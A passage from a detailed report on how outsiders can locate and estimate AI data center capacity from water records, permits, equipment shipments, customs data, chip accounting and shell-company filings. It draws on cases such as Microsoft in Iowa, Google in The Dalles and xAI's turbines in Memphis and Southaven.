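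The figure of 11.5 million gallons is also probably out of date. Axios' *Data centers are not to blame for central Iowa water crisis* (2025) gives it as the most that Microsoft's five sites use in a month. At that rate, the sites would have needed six months of maximum use to reach the 2024 total, yet Microsoft (2025) says they use cooling water less than 15% of the year. The figure is probably the 2022 peak, repeated after the sites had grown.

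If all 11.5 million gallons had evaporated steadily over the month, they would have removed 40 MW of heat. Microsoft says the water passes through the system two to five times before it goes to the sewer. If that means C is between 2 and 5, the estimate falls to 20 to 32 MW. But the data centers use water only when the outside temperature is above about 85 °F (29.4 °C), to cool the incoming air that cools the servers. If they used water for a third of the month and evaporation matched the heat load during those hours, the load was 60 to 96 MW.

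Microsoft's *Iowa, USA* (2023) gives the sites' average water use in 2022 as 0.19 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, which allows another estimate. If July accounted for between a quarter and a half of the year's water, IT power averaged between 52 and 105 MW over the year. The two ranges agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about the weather, and neither separates the supercomputer from Microsoft's other servers.

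An observer with the July bill and no knowledge of GPT-4 could have concluded that Microsoft was running data centers in West Des Moines, probably drawing tens of megawatts. The bill contained no evidence of AI chips, OpenAI or training. Microsoft had announced a supercomputer for OpenAI in 2020, but it kept the location secret and had data centers in many other places.

A series of monthly bills also would not have revealed when the run started or stopped. If the supercomputer drew 20 MW of the 52 to 105 MW, switching it off would have reduced water use by about 20 to 40%, but a cool week or two could have reduced it by as much. In January, the same run would have needed no cooling water. Microsoft used only 2.1 million gallons in May 2025, according to Techstrong IT, even though the servers presumably ran all month.

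High water use alone doesn't identify a data center. Axios' *The three largest water users in West Des Moines* (2026) lists Microsoft alongside the owner of a shopping mall and a commercial property company.

The utility's limits on peak water use are a better guide to capacity than annual use, because the cooling system has to cope with the hottest day. Microsoft's agreement allows up to 5 million gallons a day, 27 times its average use in 2024. Full evaporative cooling with that much water could remove roughly 270 to 430 MW of heat. The sites used 246 MW of electricity, so this estimate is much closer than the 21 MW inferred from their annual water use. It should be somewhat high, because the agreement also leaves room for another campus.

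### Google's water in The Dalles

Outsiders may be unable to get a data center's water records. In September 2021 Mike Rogoway, a reporter for *The Oregonian*, asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centers there had used in 2020. The city refused, calling the figure a trade secret. The county's district attorney ordered the city to release it, but the city sued the newspaper instead on October 29 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *City of The Dalles v. Rogoway*). Google paid more than $100,000 toward the lawsuit (Moss, 2022, *We Now Know How Much Water Google’s Oregon Data Centers Use*).

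The parties settled in December 2022, after Google dropped its objection. The settlement, attached to Wasco County Circuit Court's *Stipulated General Judgment of Dismissal* (2022), required the city to release annual totals for 2012 to 2021, and for later years on request, but let it keep arguing that individual meter readings are trade secrets. Google then said it would no longer claim secrecy for site-level water use anywhere in the country, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon’s city of The Dalles*. The newspaper got what it wanted, but the case set no precedent because no judge decided whether such figures are public.

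The city metered 355.1 million gallons at Google's Oregon datacenter in 2021. *Google reveals how much water its datacenter at Oregon gulps* (Tech Newsday, 2022) gives Google's own figure for that year as 274.5 million. The city probably counted withdrawal and Google counted consumption. If so, the gap is the drained water, and C, the ratio of water withdrawn to water drained, is about 4.4, which is plausible for cooling towers. Evaporating 274.5 million gallons over a year removes an average of 81 MW of heat.

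Water use has kept rising. City records obtained by Ehrlich (2026), in *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*, show 383.9 million gallons in 2023 and 434.4 million in 2024, and Latitude Media reports about 550 million in 2025. If Google still consumed the same share, evaporation removed about 125 MW of heat in 2025. These annual totals help show that a large site is operating and growing, but they are too coarse to reveal a training run. A 90-day run that added 50 MW would raise the city's annual reading by about 54 million gallons. That is close to the actual increase of 50.5 million from 2023 to 2024, which new buildings or a hot summer could explain just as well.

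### Disclosure rules in 2025 and 2026

Several American states have since considered making water figures public by law:

- Utah's H.B. 76, which became law in March 2026, requires large data centers to report every year. According to Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*, the state will publish the full reports, including each site's name and annual withdrawal. If a company claims confidentiality, the state will still list the withdrawal but protect everything else.
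- New Jersey's 2026 law requires reports twice a year on peak daily water use, water sources, and the energy used for cooling and IT equipment. An analyst could do much more with these figures, but News From The States notes that the state will release summaries and that the law restricts access to the details.
- Virginia's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that has water suppliers report deliveries to data centers, including reclaimed water, every month or as often as practicable (LegiList's *SB 553* (2026)). Monthly data would be the most useful of the three for detecting changes in load.

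Government Technology reports that California's governor vetoed a disclosure bill in 2025 and that legislators introduced two more in 2026. An Arizona proposal for annual audits also failed, according to the Western States Water Council's *Data Centers Topical Report* (2026).

Where no such law exists, outsiders may have to sue. In September 2025 an environmental group sued Racine, Wisconsin, which supplies water to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, after waiting 210 days for figures on the site's projected water use. The city released them two days later, and Microsoft waived its request for trade-secret treatment (Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Data Centers Could Use 8.4 Million Gallons of Water Per Year* (2025)). As in The Dalles, no ruling was needed because the company changed its position.

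Official records can also omit some water use. Fortune (2026) describes developers in Georgia and Arizona who took water they were prohibited from using. Residents uncovered both cases after noticing low water pressure in Georgia and dust control work in Arizona. Dust control during construction has nothing to do with computing, so even an accurate total can overstate the water used for cooling.

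### Why low water use does not mean little computing

The Racine figures show that a very large AI site may need little water. The first phase of the Mount Pleasant campus would use 2.8 million gallons a year, which Microsoft compares to a typical restaurant's use. Evaporative cooling for the site's estimated 369 MW of IT power would use about 3.4 million gallons a day, so the year's supply would last less than 20 hours.

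The site needs so little water because its sealed cooling loop, like an air-cooled chiller, evaporates none. The projected peak of 234,000 gallons a day corresponds to at most 25 MW of evaporative cooling, which is consistent with Microsoft's statement that the sealed loop will cool more than 90% of the facility. An analyst who assumed that evaporation cooled the whole site would underestimate its cooling load by a factor of about 15 using the peak figure, and would get less than 1 MW using the annual total.

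Microsoft says closed-loop chip cooling is its standard for new designs from 2026, so water records will probably become less useful for its newest AI sites. Ranking its older sites by water use is already misleading. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft withdrew more water in Singapore than in Boydton, Virginia, but used nine times as much electricity in Boydton. Low water use could mean an idle site with cooling towers or a busy one without them, and an overhead image of the cooling equipment is often enough to tell which.

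## What air, building and zoning permits disclose

Permits usually appear earlier than water bills, because a developer has to describe a building or an engine to the authorities before constructing or installing it. Permits can include a data center's address, its layout and the power of every generator, but they describe what the developer plans, which may differ from what is built.

### From zoning to tax relief

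American projects typically produce these documents, in roughly this order:

| Document | What it usually contains | Who it names | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning request or site plan | Property boundaries, building footprints, planned phases | Landowner or developer | Before construction |
| Environmental review | Expected power and water use, noise, traffic | Project sponsor | Before the approvals that depend on it, if a law requires a review |
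| Building and electrical permits | Floor plans, construction value, electrical equipment | Owner and contractors | Before each phase of work, with final inspections shortly before opening |
| Air permit | Number, model and power of generators or turbines, and their potential emissions | Owner or operator of the equipment | Normally before installation |
| Tax abatement agreement | Minimum investment, jobs, deadlines | Company receiving the tax relief | Before construction or early in it |

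A data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so a zoning file can be public more than a year before any server runs. But xAI announced its first Memphis data center in June 2024, and Data Center Dynamics reports that it went live in July. The company had moved into an existing factory building, which may not need new zoning.

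Zoning files are the best guide to how large a campus will eventually be, because developers often seek approval for all phases at once, but they are a much weaker guide to its power. Air permit applications often contain the most information. Epoch AI has found blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name in them, although the named owner may be an unfamiliar subsidiary.

Estimating IT power from the investment promised in a tax agreement requires knowing whether the figure includes servers. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, of which $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. A promised investment of $3 billion would therefore correspond to about 79 MW if it includes servers, or 250 MW if it covers only land and construction.

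Outsiders need several kinds of sources to assess some sites. Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio combines weatherproof tents, rented facilities and conventional halls. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI estimated the site's computing capacity from land-use maps, gas turbine permits and images of cooling equipment.

### Estimating power from backup generators

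Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air permit for them even if it runs them only during tests and power cuts. The permit allows a simple estimate:

backup capacity = (number of generators − spare units) × power of each

A hypothetical permit application might list 72 generators of 3 MW each, including 12 spares. The other 60 can supply 180 MW, close to the 174 MW of facility power for the cluster of 100,000 H100s. An analyst who overlooked the spares would calculate 216 MW. The application might also include generators for buildings that the developer won't start for years, so it helps to count the units in a recent image of the site.

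The method assumes that the operator wants to keep the whole site running through a power cut. Epoch AI finds that this is often true, but that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. There are several likely reasons:

- Training can tolerate interruptions. The developer regularly saves a copy of the run's progress, called a checkpoint, so a power cut costs only the work since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart. Generators might then support only the storage, the network and some of the cooling.
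- Full backup becomes unwieldy at this scale. A 1 GW site would need more than 330 generators of 3 MW, and their potential emissions could bring the site under stricter air rules.
- Some sites have other forms of backup. At xAI's Memphis site, Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* describes 150 MW of batteries for riding through outages and a plan to keep some gas turbines in reserve.

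If the generators in the example covered only a third of the load, the site would need 540 MW rather than 180 MW. The generator total is a reasonable estimate of facility power for a conventional cloud data center. For a very large AI site, it is closer to a minimum, and even that holds only once the operator has installed all the units.

Outsiders can also use generator permits to count data centers nationwide. In 2025, Business Insider used them to identify 1,240 American data centers built or approved for construction by the end of 2024. Such a count includes some projects that will never open and misses sites whose generators are too small to need a permit. Like satellite images, it doesn't distinguish AI data centers from others.

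### The xAI turbines in Memphis

xAI's gas turbines are the best-documented case of equipment not matching permits, because of a dispute over whether such turbines can be exempt from air permits.

When xAI's first Memphis site opened, its grid connection was far too small for its chips, so the company brought in turbines. By August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that later represented opponents of the project, believed that 18 were on the site without a permit. xAI applied for a permit in January 2025, but only for 15 turbines that it intended to keep (DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*). In the application, xAI estimated that these would emit nearly 10 tons of formaldehyde a year, just under the threshold for much stricter regulation (Capacity Media's *Musk's xAI data centre allegedly running illegal gas turbines*).

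That spring, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines. According to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*, the law center had sent a photographer up in an airplane with a handheld thermal camera, and the thermal images showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat. The mayor of Memphis had claimed that only 15 were in use (Willison 2025). Leftover heat from turbines that had recently stopped is unlikely to explain the other 18, so the images are strong evidence against the mayor's figure, though they do not show how much power each turbine was producing.

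xAI's consultant argued that the company needed no permit for turbines that stayed less than a year, because the rules allowed temporary sources for up to 364 days. The local health department did not step in, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center told the news organization Floodlight (Floodlight's *A different set of rules*).

The Federation of American Scientists describes the 35 turbines as a clear violation of a 2024 permit for 15 temporary ones. That appears to be wrong, since xAI didn't apply for a permit until January 2025, and the county approved 15 permanent turbines that July. In April 2025 xAI had no turbine permit, and the dispute was over whether it needed one. The company later removed many turbines as grid power arrived, and an October 2025 satellite image shows 12.

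### A larger power plant in Southaven

xAI put the turbines for its second data center, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on land owned by an affiliate, MZX Tech. Epoch AI suggested that xAI may have wanted faster approval.

On July 29, 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator agreed that turbines on trailers were exempt from permits if each stayed less than 12 months. The first turbines arrived three days later. The regulator made no public announcement, and much of what outsiders know about the following months comes from emails that opponents obtained through records requests. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, collected these emails in its *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026).

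In September 2025, xAI's consultant told the regulator that 18 turbines would have a combined output of 400.5 MW. Later emails implied at least 354 MW for the same number. An official inventory published the following summer probably explains the difference. Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists each turbine's nameplate capacity, which is its official maximum, and a lower output expected in local conditions. It also gives the date each turbine arrived, so an analyst can reconstruct how the plant grew:

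| Date | Turbines | Nameplate capacity (MW) | Expected local output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | 405 | 364 |
| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 576 | 505 |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,776 | 1,702 |

The consultant's two totals are each within 3% of the corresponding figure for 18 turbines. The inventory also provides a good test of counting turbines from above. Opponents counted 18 in aerial photographs from October 31, 2025, and at least 27 in an image from February 9, 2026, and both counts match the inventory.

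Thermal images from the October flight showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running, five of a smaller model and four of a larger one. At the outputs listed in the inventory, those nine could have supplied at most about 175 MW, less than half of the installed capacity. Together, the images and the inventory give a rough ceiling on generation that day, provided the camera missed no running turbines.

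In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency reiterated that turbines like xAI's in Southaven need state permits before they operate. Nearly two weeks later, Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the site and found xAI still running them (*We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*). DroneXL (2026) reports that more than a dozen were running.

Mississippi published a draft permit for a permanent plant on January 16, 2026, more than five months after the first temporary turbine arrived. An official had told the EPA that management wanted the draft out by January 15, according to an email quoted by Our Tupelo (2026). In March the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines, the Mississippi Free Press reported, and opponents appealed the next month. Someone who relied on public notices would have learned of the plant late, and would have read about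 turbines that xAI had not yet built.

Supply problems then delayed some of the permanent turbines, and xAI brought in 42 more temporary ones between late March and mid-July. The NAACP's lawsuit, filed in April, referred to at least 27 turbines, which was true but out of date, because the inventory shows 34 on the site by the end of March.

The order, signed on July 30, sets a retirement date for every temporary turbine. If xAI kept to the schedule, 58 remained in late November, with an expected output of 1,429 MW. That could support 1,020 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 1,190 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI estimated 1,246 MW for Colossus 2 at that time. The figures are reasonably close, but the comparison leaves out any permanent turbines or grid power in use and assumes that xAI held no temporary turbines in reserve.

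The order also requires reports every two weeks on which turbines xAI has permanently shut down, and continuous temperature and pressure data from the 14 smaller turbines after emissions testing. If outsiders obtained those data, they could tell when the 14 were running. But these turbines account for only about 11% of the temporary fleet's expected output in July, and the order schedules all 14 to retire by the end of 2026.

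### The lawsuit over the exemption

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act in April 2026, seeking pollution controls and civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security (DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*).

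The July order favors xAI as well. In it, Mississippi's regulator agrees that the company has not violated the state's air permitting requirements. The federal court has since taken a different view:

- On October 19 it ruled that the Justice Department may take part in the case but cannot dismiss it, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice is one of the groups representing the NAACP.
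- On October 23 the Justice Department asked the court to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection (Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026)).
- On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion does not bind the court, as reported by Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

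The case continues, and the October 30 ruling did not impose penalties or order xAI to stop the turbines. If the judge's reading stands, companies will find it harder to run large trailer-mounted power plants without a public permit, at least under rules like Mississippi's.

### When the permits are missing or wrong

In Southaven, an exemption for supposedly temporary equipment removed the public record. Many authorities also exempt small generators or cover them with a general permit that requires little detail, so a 1 MW data center may leave no more paperwork than an office building with emergency power.

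Many American local governments put permits in searchable online databases, but others release them only on request, and an analyst may not know which office to ask. Epoch AI notes that rules differ even more between countries, and that without such documents it is hard to tell what is planned for a site before construction starts.

Faster approvals can reduce what the public record discloses. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to look for ways to exclude large data center projects from detailed environmental review. An excluded project might never get the long federal study that would have described its power and water needs and the alternatives considered. It would normally still need state air permits and local building permits, so outsiders should lose the most information where the federal review would have been the only detailed public document.

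Even a complete permit file can become outdated. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and an analyst who still counted that phase toward the site's capacity on its original schedule would have been wrong. A later permit might correct the schedule, but a developer who is only running late often has no reason to file one, and a new satellite image would show the delay sooner.

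## Tracing transformers, turbines, server racks and chips

A permit describes equipment that a developer plans to install. An order is better evidence because the buyer has usually paid a deposit, and a delivery is stronger evidence than an order. Large transformers and gas turbines are especially useful to outsiders because few companies make them, buyers wait years for them, and trucks need special permission to carry them. AI chips are much easier to move, so analysts mostly estimate how many exist and who bought them instead of following them to a building.

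### Heavy equipment on the road

The waiting times below are approximate and grow longer when demand is high.

| Equipment | Wait after ordering | What an order suggests | What a delivery shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | 2 to 4 years | Someone expects to need a large power connection | The likely limit on a site's power, months before it can draw any |
| Large gas turbine | 3 years or more | A utility or developer plans a power plant | Generating capacity at a place, up to a year or so before it runs |
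| Chillers | 6 to 12 months | A large building will need cooling | Part of the site's cooling capacity, a few months before opening |
| Liquid-cooled racks | Months | A company is buying AI computing | AI chips on the site, weeks or months before they run |

A large transformer can weigh 100 to 400 tonnes. The usual limit for a loaded truck on American highways is about 36 tonnes, so the hauler needs a permit from each state on the route and may have to close roads. The permit gives the weight, route and dates, and local newspapers often photograph the convoy. But the buyer may be a utility that wants the transformer as a spare or for a customer other than an AI data center.

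Even at the right site, a transformer's rating gives only a rough estimate of the power supply. Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and a data center can usually draw about 0.95 MW per MVA. Two 200 MVA transformers could therefore supply 380 MW, or only 190 MW if one is a spare. The lower figure would be about right for the 174 MW cluster of 100,000 H100s.

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. They publish the size of their order books, but seldom the name of every customer. Some entries only reserve a place on the production line, and these can be as speculative as requests for a grid connection. Smaller turbines may not appear as new orders, because a developer can rent them from a company that already owns them.

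Chillers are weaker evidence because manufacturers such as Carrier and Trane also sell them to hospitals and airports. Only the number would be suspicious.

The racks are the best evidence of AI computing, but they are the easiest of the four to move unnoticed. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes. A cluster of 100,000 of these chips would fill about 1,400 racks weighing roughly 1,900 tonnes, or fewer than 100 ordinary truckloads by weight. A busy warehouse can receive that many trucks in a day. Outsiders can learn more from the companies that assemble the racks, such as Foxconn and Quanta, because Taiwan requires listed companies to publish their revenue every month. A jump in revenue suggests that many racks have shipped, but it doesn't show where they went.

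Bills of lading, in which carriers list a shipment's sender, recipient and cargo, can reveal some of these destinations. US customs releases data from the manifests of arriving ships, and commercial services sell it in searchable form. However, importers can ask officials to withhold their names, and there is no comparable release for air cargo. Transformers cross oceans by ship, but AI servers usually go by air, so the public data is least complete for servers, the most informative equipment.

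### What customs records can and can't follow

Wasil and colleagues propose looking for a surge in GPU imports far beyond what a region's declared data centers need. They note that a country could avoid detection by making its own chips or using older ones. Their precedent is Blue Lantern, a US program in which officials check the buyers of defense exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. The check after delivery matters most here because customs entries record a border crossing, and the goods can be moved again afterward.

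Customs data work best for whole countries. A data explorer described in Epoch AI's *AI chips* combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. It shows that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the method relies on nearly all advanced AI chips going through Taiwan for packaging, where manufacturers join the processor to its memory. The article also puts China's share of the number of chips at 18%. China's shares of capacity and chips imply that its average chip has about half the computing capacity of the average chip elsewhere, so a chip count can be misleading unless the analyst knows the models.

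The records are much less useful for finding a single cluster, partly because tariff codes are so broad. World Trade Atlas, an unofficial website, warns that the codes it groups as AI-related include all processors, controllers, memory and computer assemblies. Tom's Hardware notes that product code 84 includes PCs, AI servers and nuclear reactors. Taiwan's exports to the United States rose from $111.3 billion in 2024 to $198.2 billion in 2025. AI servers probably account for much of the increase, but the category is too broad to show how much. Monthly figures on AI-related imports, such as those from the Federal Reserve (2026), can show a surge but not which buildings received the equipment.

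Chips also disappear from chip trade statistics when a factory builds them into something else. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chip production to meet its needs, yet its reported chip imports are only 3% of the world total. Many of the missing chips presumably arrive inside finished goods. If a factory in Mexico installs Taiwanese chips in a server, US customs records the import of a computer from Mexico. If a factory in Texas builds the server and trucks it to Abilene, customs has no record of the finished server.

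Intermediaries make it even harder to find the final user. A September 2026 report on restricted Nvidia chips by the nonprofit C4ADS (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, imported $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. The reporting identifies a buyer, but not the data centers where the chips run. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that intermediaries had diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The average of $268,000 per shipment is roughly the price of one eight-GPU server. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the diversion, in part because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

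Analysts can compare the exporting country's trade records with the importing country's. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries record trade. Importing countries usually record where goods originated, while exporting countries usually record where they are headed. If a Malaysian server travels through Hong Kong, China can record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong.

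Even a precise tariff code does not help trace equipment that shippers declare as something else. In October 2026, Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The servers were in transit from one Asian country to another.

### A server from Gigabyte

A server found in Shanghai in 2026 shows how far a delivery can be traced through paperwork. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, buys Nvidia processors and builds them into servers. The chips in this one were under US export controls. In late November, Gigabyte spokesman Vincent Liu said the company had shipped the server to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026)).

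If Liu is right, an observer with Gigabyte's sales records and Taiwan's export records could have traced the server from the factory to Malaysia. Both sets of records would have described that shipment accurately but given the wrong country for the server's final location. That location became known only because someone found the server.

xAI's turbines in Southaven are the opposite case. The state's inventory gives each one's arrival date, but nothing about its journey there.

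### Counting chips worldwide

Chip accounting starts from production and avoids the need to follow shipments:

untraced remainder = chips made − chips attributed to known owners

In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* used this method with Epoch AI's data. It calls the units chips, but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, for example, gives the world total as 20 million H100-equivalents.

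| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total made | 20.2 | 100% |

The remainder is about 4.5 million. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further tracing could reduce this to on the order of a million, which it uses as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

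Epoch AI estimates chip totals rather than tracking individual chips. For Nvidia, which makes most of them, it divides revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million newer Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes another check, which compares the memory, packaging and silicon wafers needed for that many chips with industry estimates of supply.

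The evidence on who owns the chips is weaker. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides this revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates and adjusts some of the shares. It raised Meta's 2025 share from 11% to about 13% because Meta's capital spending was growing. Figures for the same company can differ considerably. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, but Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000 of the Hopper generation alone, and never confirmed whether it did. For xAI, Epoch AI works backward from the capacity of the company's known data centers, so the total would leave out any secret site.

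Because the remainder is production minus the traced number, an error in the production estimate can cause a proportionally larger error in the remainder. If production were 10% higher than estimated and the traced number stayed the same, the remainder would rise 45%, from 4.5 million to 6.5 million. The real effect would probably be smaller because the traced number would rise too, since Epoch AI assigns many owners a percentage of Nvidia's sales.

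These figures are out of date. According to Epoch AI, the ownership data run only to the end of 2025, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at the same rate, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. About 9 million of those would be untraced, assuming the untraced share hadn't changed.

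That assumption could be wrong in either direction. The five largest cloud and internet companies increased their share of the world's AI computing from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025, which would tend to shrink the remainder. But Nvidia reported that customers outside this group led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. Google's TPUs may also become harder to trace. Epoch AI has attributed all of them to Google, but Broadcom, which supplies them, planned to start selling them to other companies, such as Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents.

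### Why untraced does not mean hidden

Most of the untraced chips probably belong to companies that do not hide them. Among the "other owners", Epoch AI lists smaller cloud providers, ordinary businesses, national laboratories and projects backed by governments outside the United States. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud providers, had 850 MW of active data center capacity. If it used only H100s, at the earlier ratio of about 690 per megawatt, it would own nearly 600,000, about a sixth of the category.

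Some chips aren't running anywhere. Epoch AI counts most chips as sold when the chip company delivers them to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and installation can take another few weeks or months. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. An H200 is as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the stockpile would count as about 600,000 H100-equivalents even though none of the chips were in use.

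The remainder is not a strict upper bound on hidden capacity either. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only the five largest designers of AI chips and starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. More importantly, a well-known company could put some of its traced chips in a secret building, so the remainder limits only the hidden capacity of unknown owners.

*How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had located facilities containing 15% of the world's AI chips, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. At least 12.7 million H100-equivalents therefore had a known owner but no known location in that data. Epoch AI more recently estimated that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, which still leaves out more than half. An owner's nationality is a poor guide to where its chips are, since American cloud companies often build abroad.

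The owner of AI chips may not be their user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, which Epoch AI's ownership data assign to the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents separate estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use, but these combine research, training and inference.

### What each method can establish about one site

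| Question | Equipment tracing | Chip accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Good evidence if AI racks arrive | Shows only that such sites must exist somewhere |
| Location | Yes, if the observer can follow a delivery to the end | No |
| Capacity | Often a limit on power | A limit on the owner's total, and the likely chip models |
| Operation | No | No |
| Attribution | The recipient, who may be an intermediary | The owner's total holdings, but not the tenant |
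| Activity | No | No |

Chip accounting is too imprecise to detect one cluster. If a company owns 4 million H100-equivalents, an estimate that could be off by 10% in either direction could miss by as much as 400,000, four times the capacity of the 100,000-chip example.

Tracing hardware can still improve an estimate for a site outsiders have already found, because the owner's purchases suggest which chips are inside, as in Epoch AI's estimates for Omaha. But a large company may spread several models across its sites.

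With the industry's cooperation, chip accounting could become chip tracking. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a system that would follow every new AI chip from fabrication to installation. The paper calls this feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that US policymakers are increasingly interested in verifying where chips are after they are sold. A tracking system could have shown that Gigabyte's server had left Malaysia, provided nobody had disabled it or fed it false information.

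## How code names, shell companies and nondisclosure agreements hide projects

A delivery record or permit may name an unfamiliar company as the recipient. Developers often set up such companies for a single project, give the project a code name, and ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). A news report about a "secret data center" can mean that the public didn't know the project existed, didn't know who was behind it, or didn't know technical details such as its water use. Outsiders have different ways around each kind of secrecy.

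### What each device hides

A code name lets officials discuss a project, or put it on a public agenda, without naming the company. Deeds and permit applications require a legal name, so the developer uses a single-purpose company, usually a limited liability company (LLC). Many of these companies register in Delaware, where an LLC's public formation papers don't have to name its owners. Officials who sign a nondisclosure agreement promise not to disclose what the developer tells them.

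| Device | Existence | Who is behind it | Technical details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code name | Not hidden once it appears in a public document | Hidden until someone links the name to a company | Not hidden |
| Single-purpose company | Not hidden, since each filing adds a record | Hidden in deeds, permits and contracts | Not hidden |
| NDA with officials | Can be hidden during early talks | Can be hidden | Often hidden, sometimes after the owner is known |

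A nondisclosure agreement that Amazon's cloud division signed with Pima County, Arizona, in March 2023 barred the county from revealing even that it was discussing the project, called Project Blue, without Amazon's written consent (Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026)). In Botetourt County, Virginia, it was publicly known that Google had paid $14 million for a 312-acre site, and the local water authority hid only how much water the data center would use. It blacked out the amounts in contracts requested by the *Roanoke Rambler*, a news outlet (WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026)).

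An NDA doesn't override public-records law, and the Pima County agreement allowed any disclosure that the law required. The developer's protection therefore depends on the law's exemptions. Virginia exempts some proprietary information that companies supply under a promise of confidentiality. Orange County, Virginia, at first used that exemption to withhold two NDAs, SWVA Today reports. When a government releases an NDA, or admits to having one, it reveals that someone is negotiating. Residents of Franklin County, Virginia, learned from a records request that officials considering a data center had signed confidentiality agreements, but not with whom, according to News From The States.

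### From Project Sucre to Meta

Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana began under the code name Project Sucre, with Laidley LLC as its official developer. *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (Riegel, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews with 12 people involved. In January 2024, Meta executives met the utility Entergy in New Orleans. In early February they met the governor, who knew which company they represented. The speaker of the state house and the acting head of the economic development agency were also in the room, but the executives didn't tell them which company it was.

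That spring the governor had his cabinet secretaries and key legislators sign NDAs. State representative Chris Turner had sponsored a bill on tax rebates for rural broadband equipment, and the speaker told him it had to be rewritten for a reason the speaker couldn't disclose. The new version gave the rebates to data centers. It became law in June, before the public had heard of the project.

Records then began to accumulate:

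| Date in 2024 | Record or report | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| July | Laidley's request to Richland Parish | A data center campus costing at least $5 billion, under the name Project Sucre |
| Summer | Application for a water quality certification | More than 2,250 acres near Holly Ridge, with the nearest roads |
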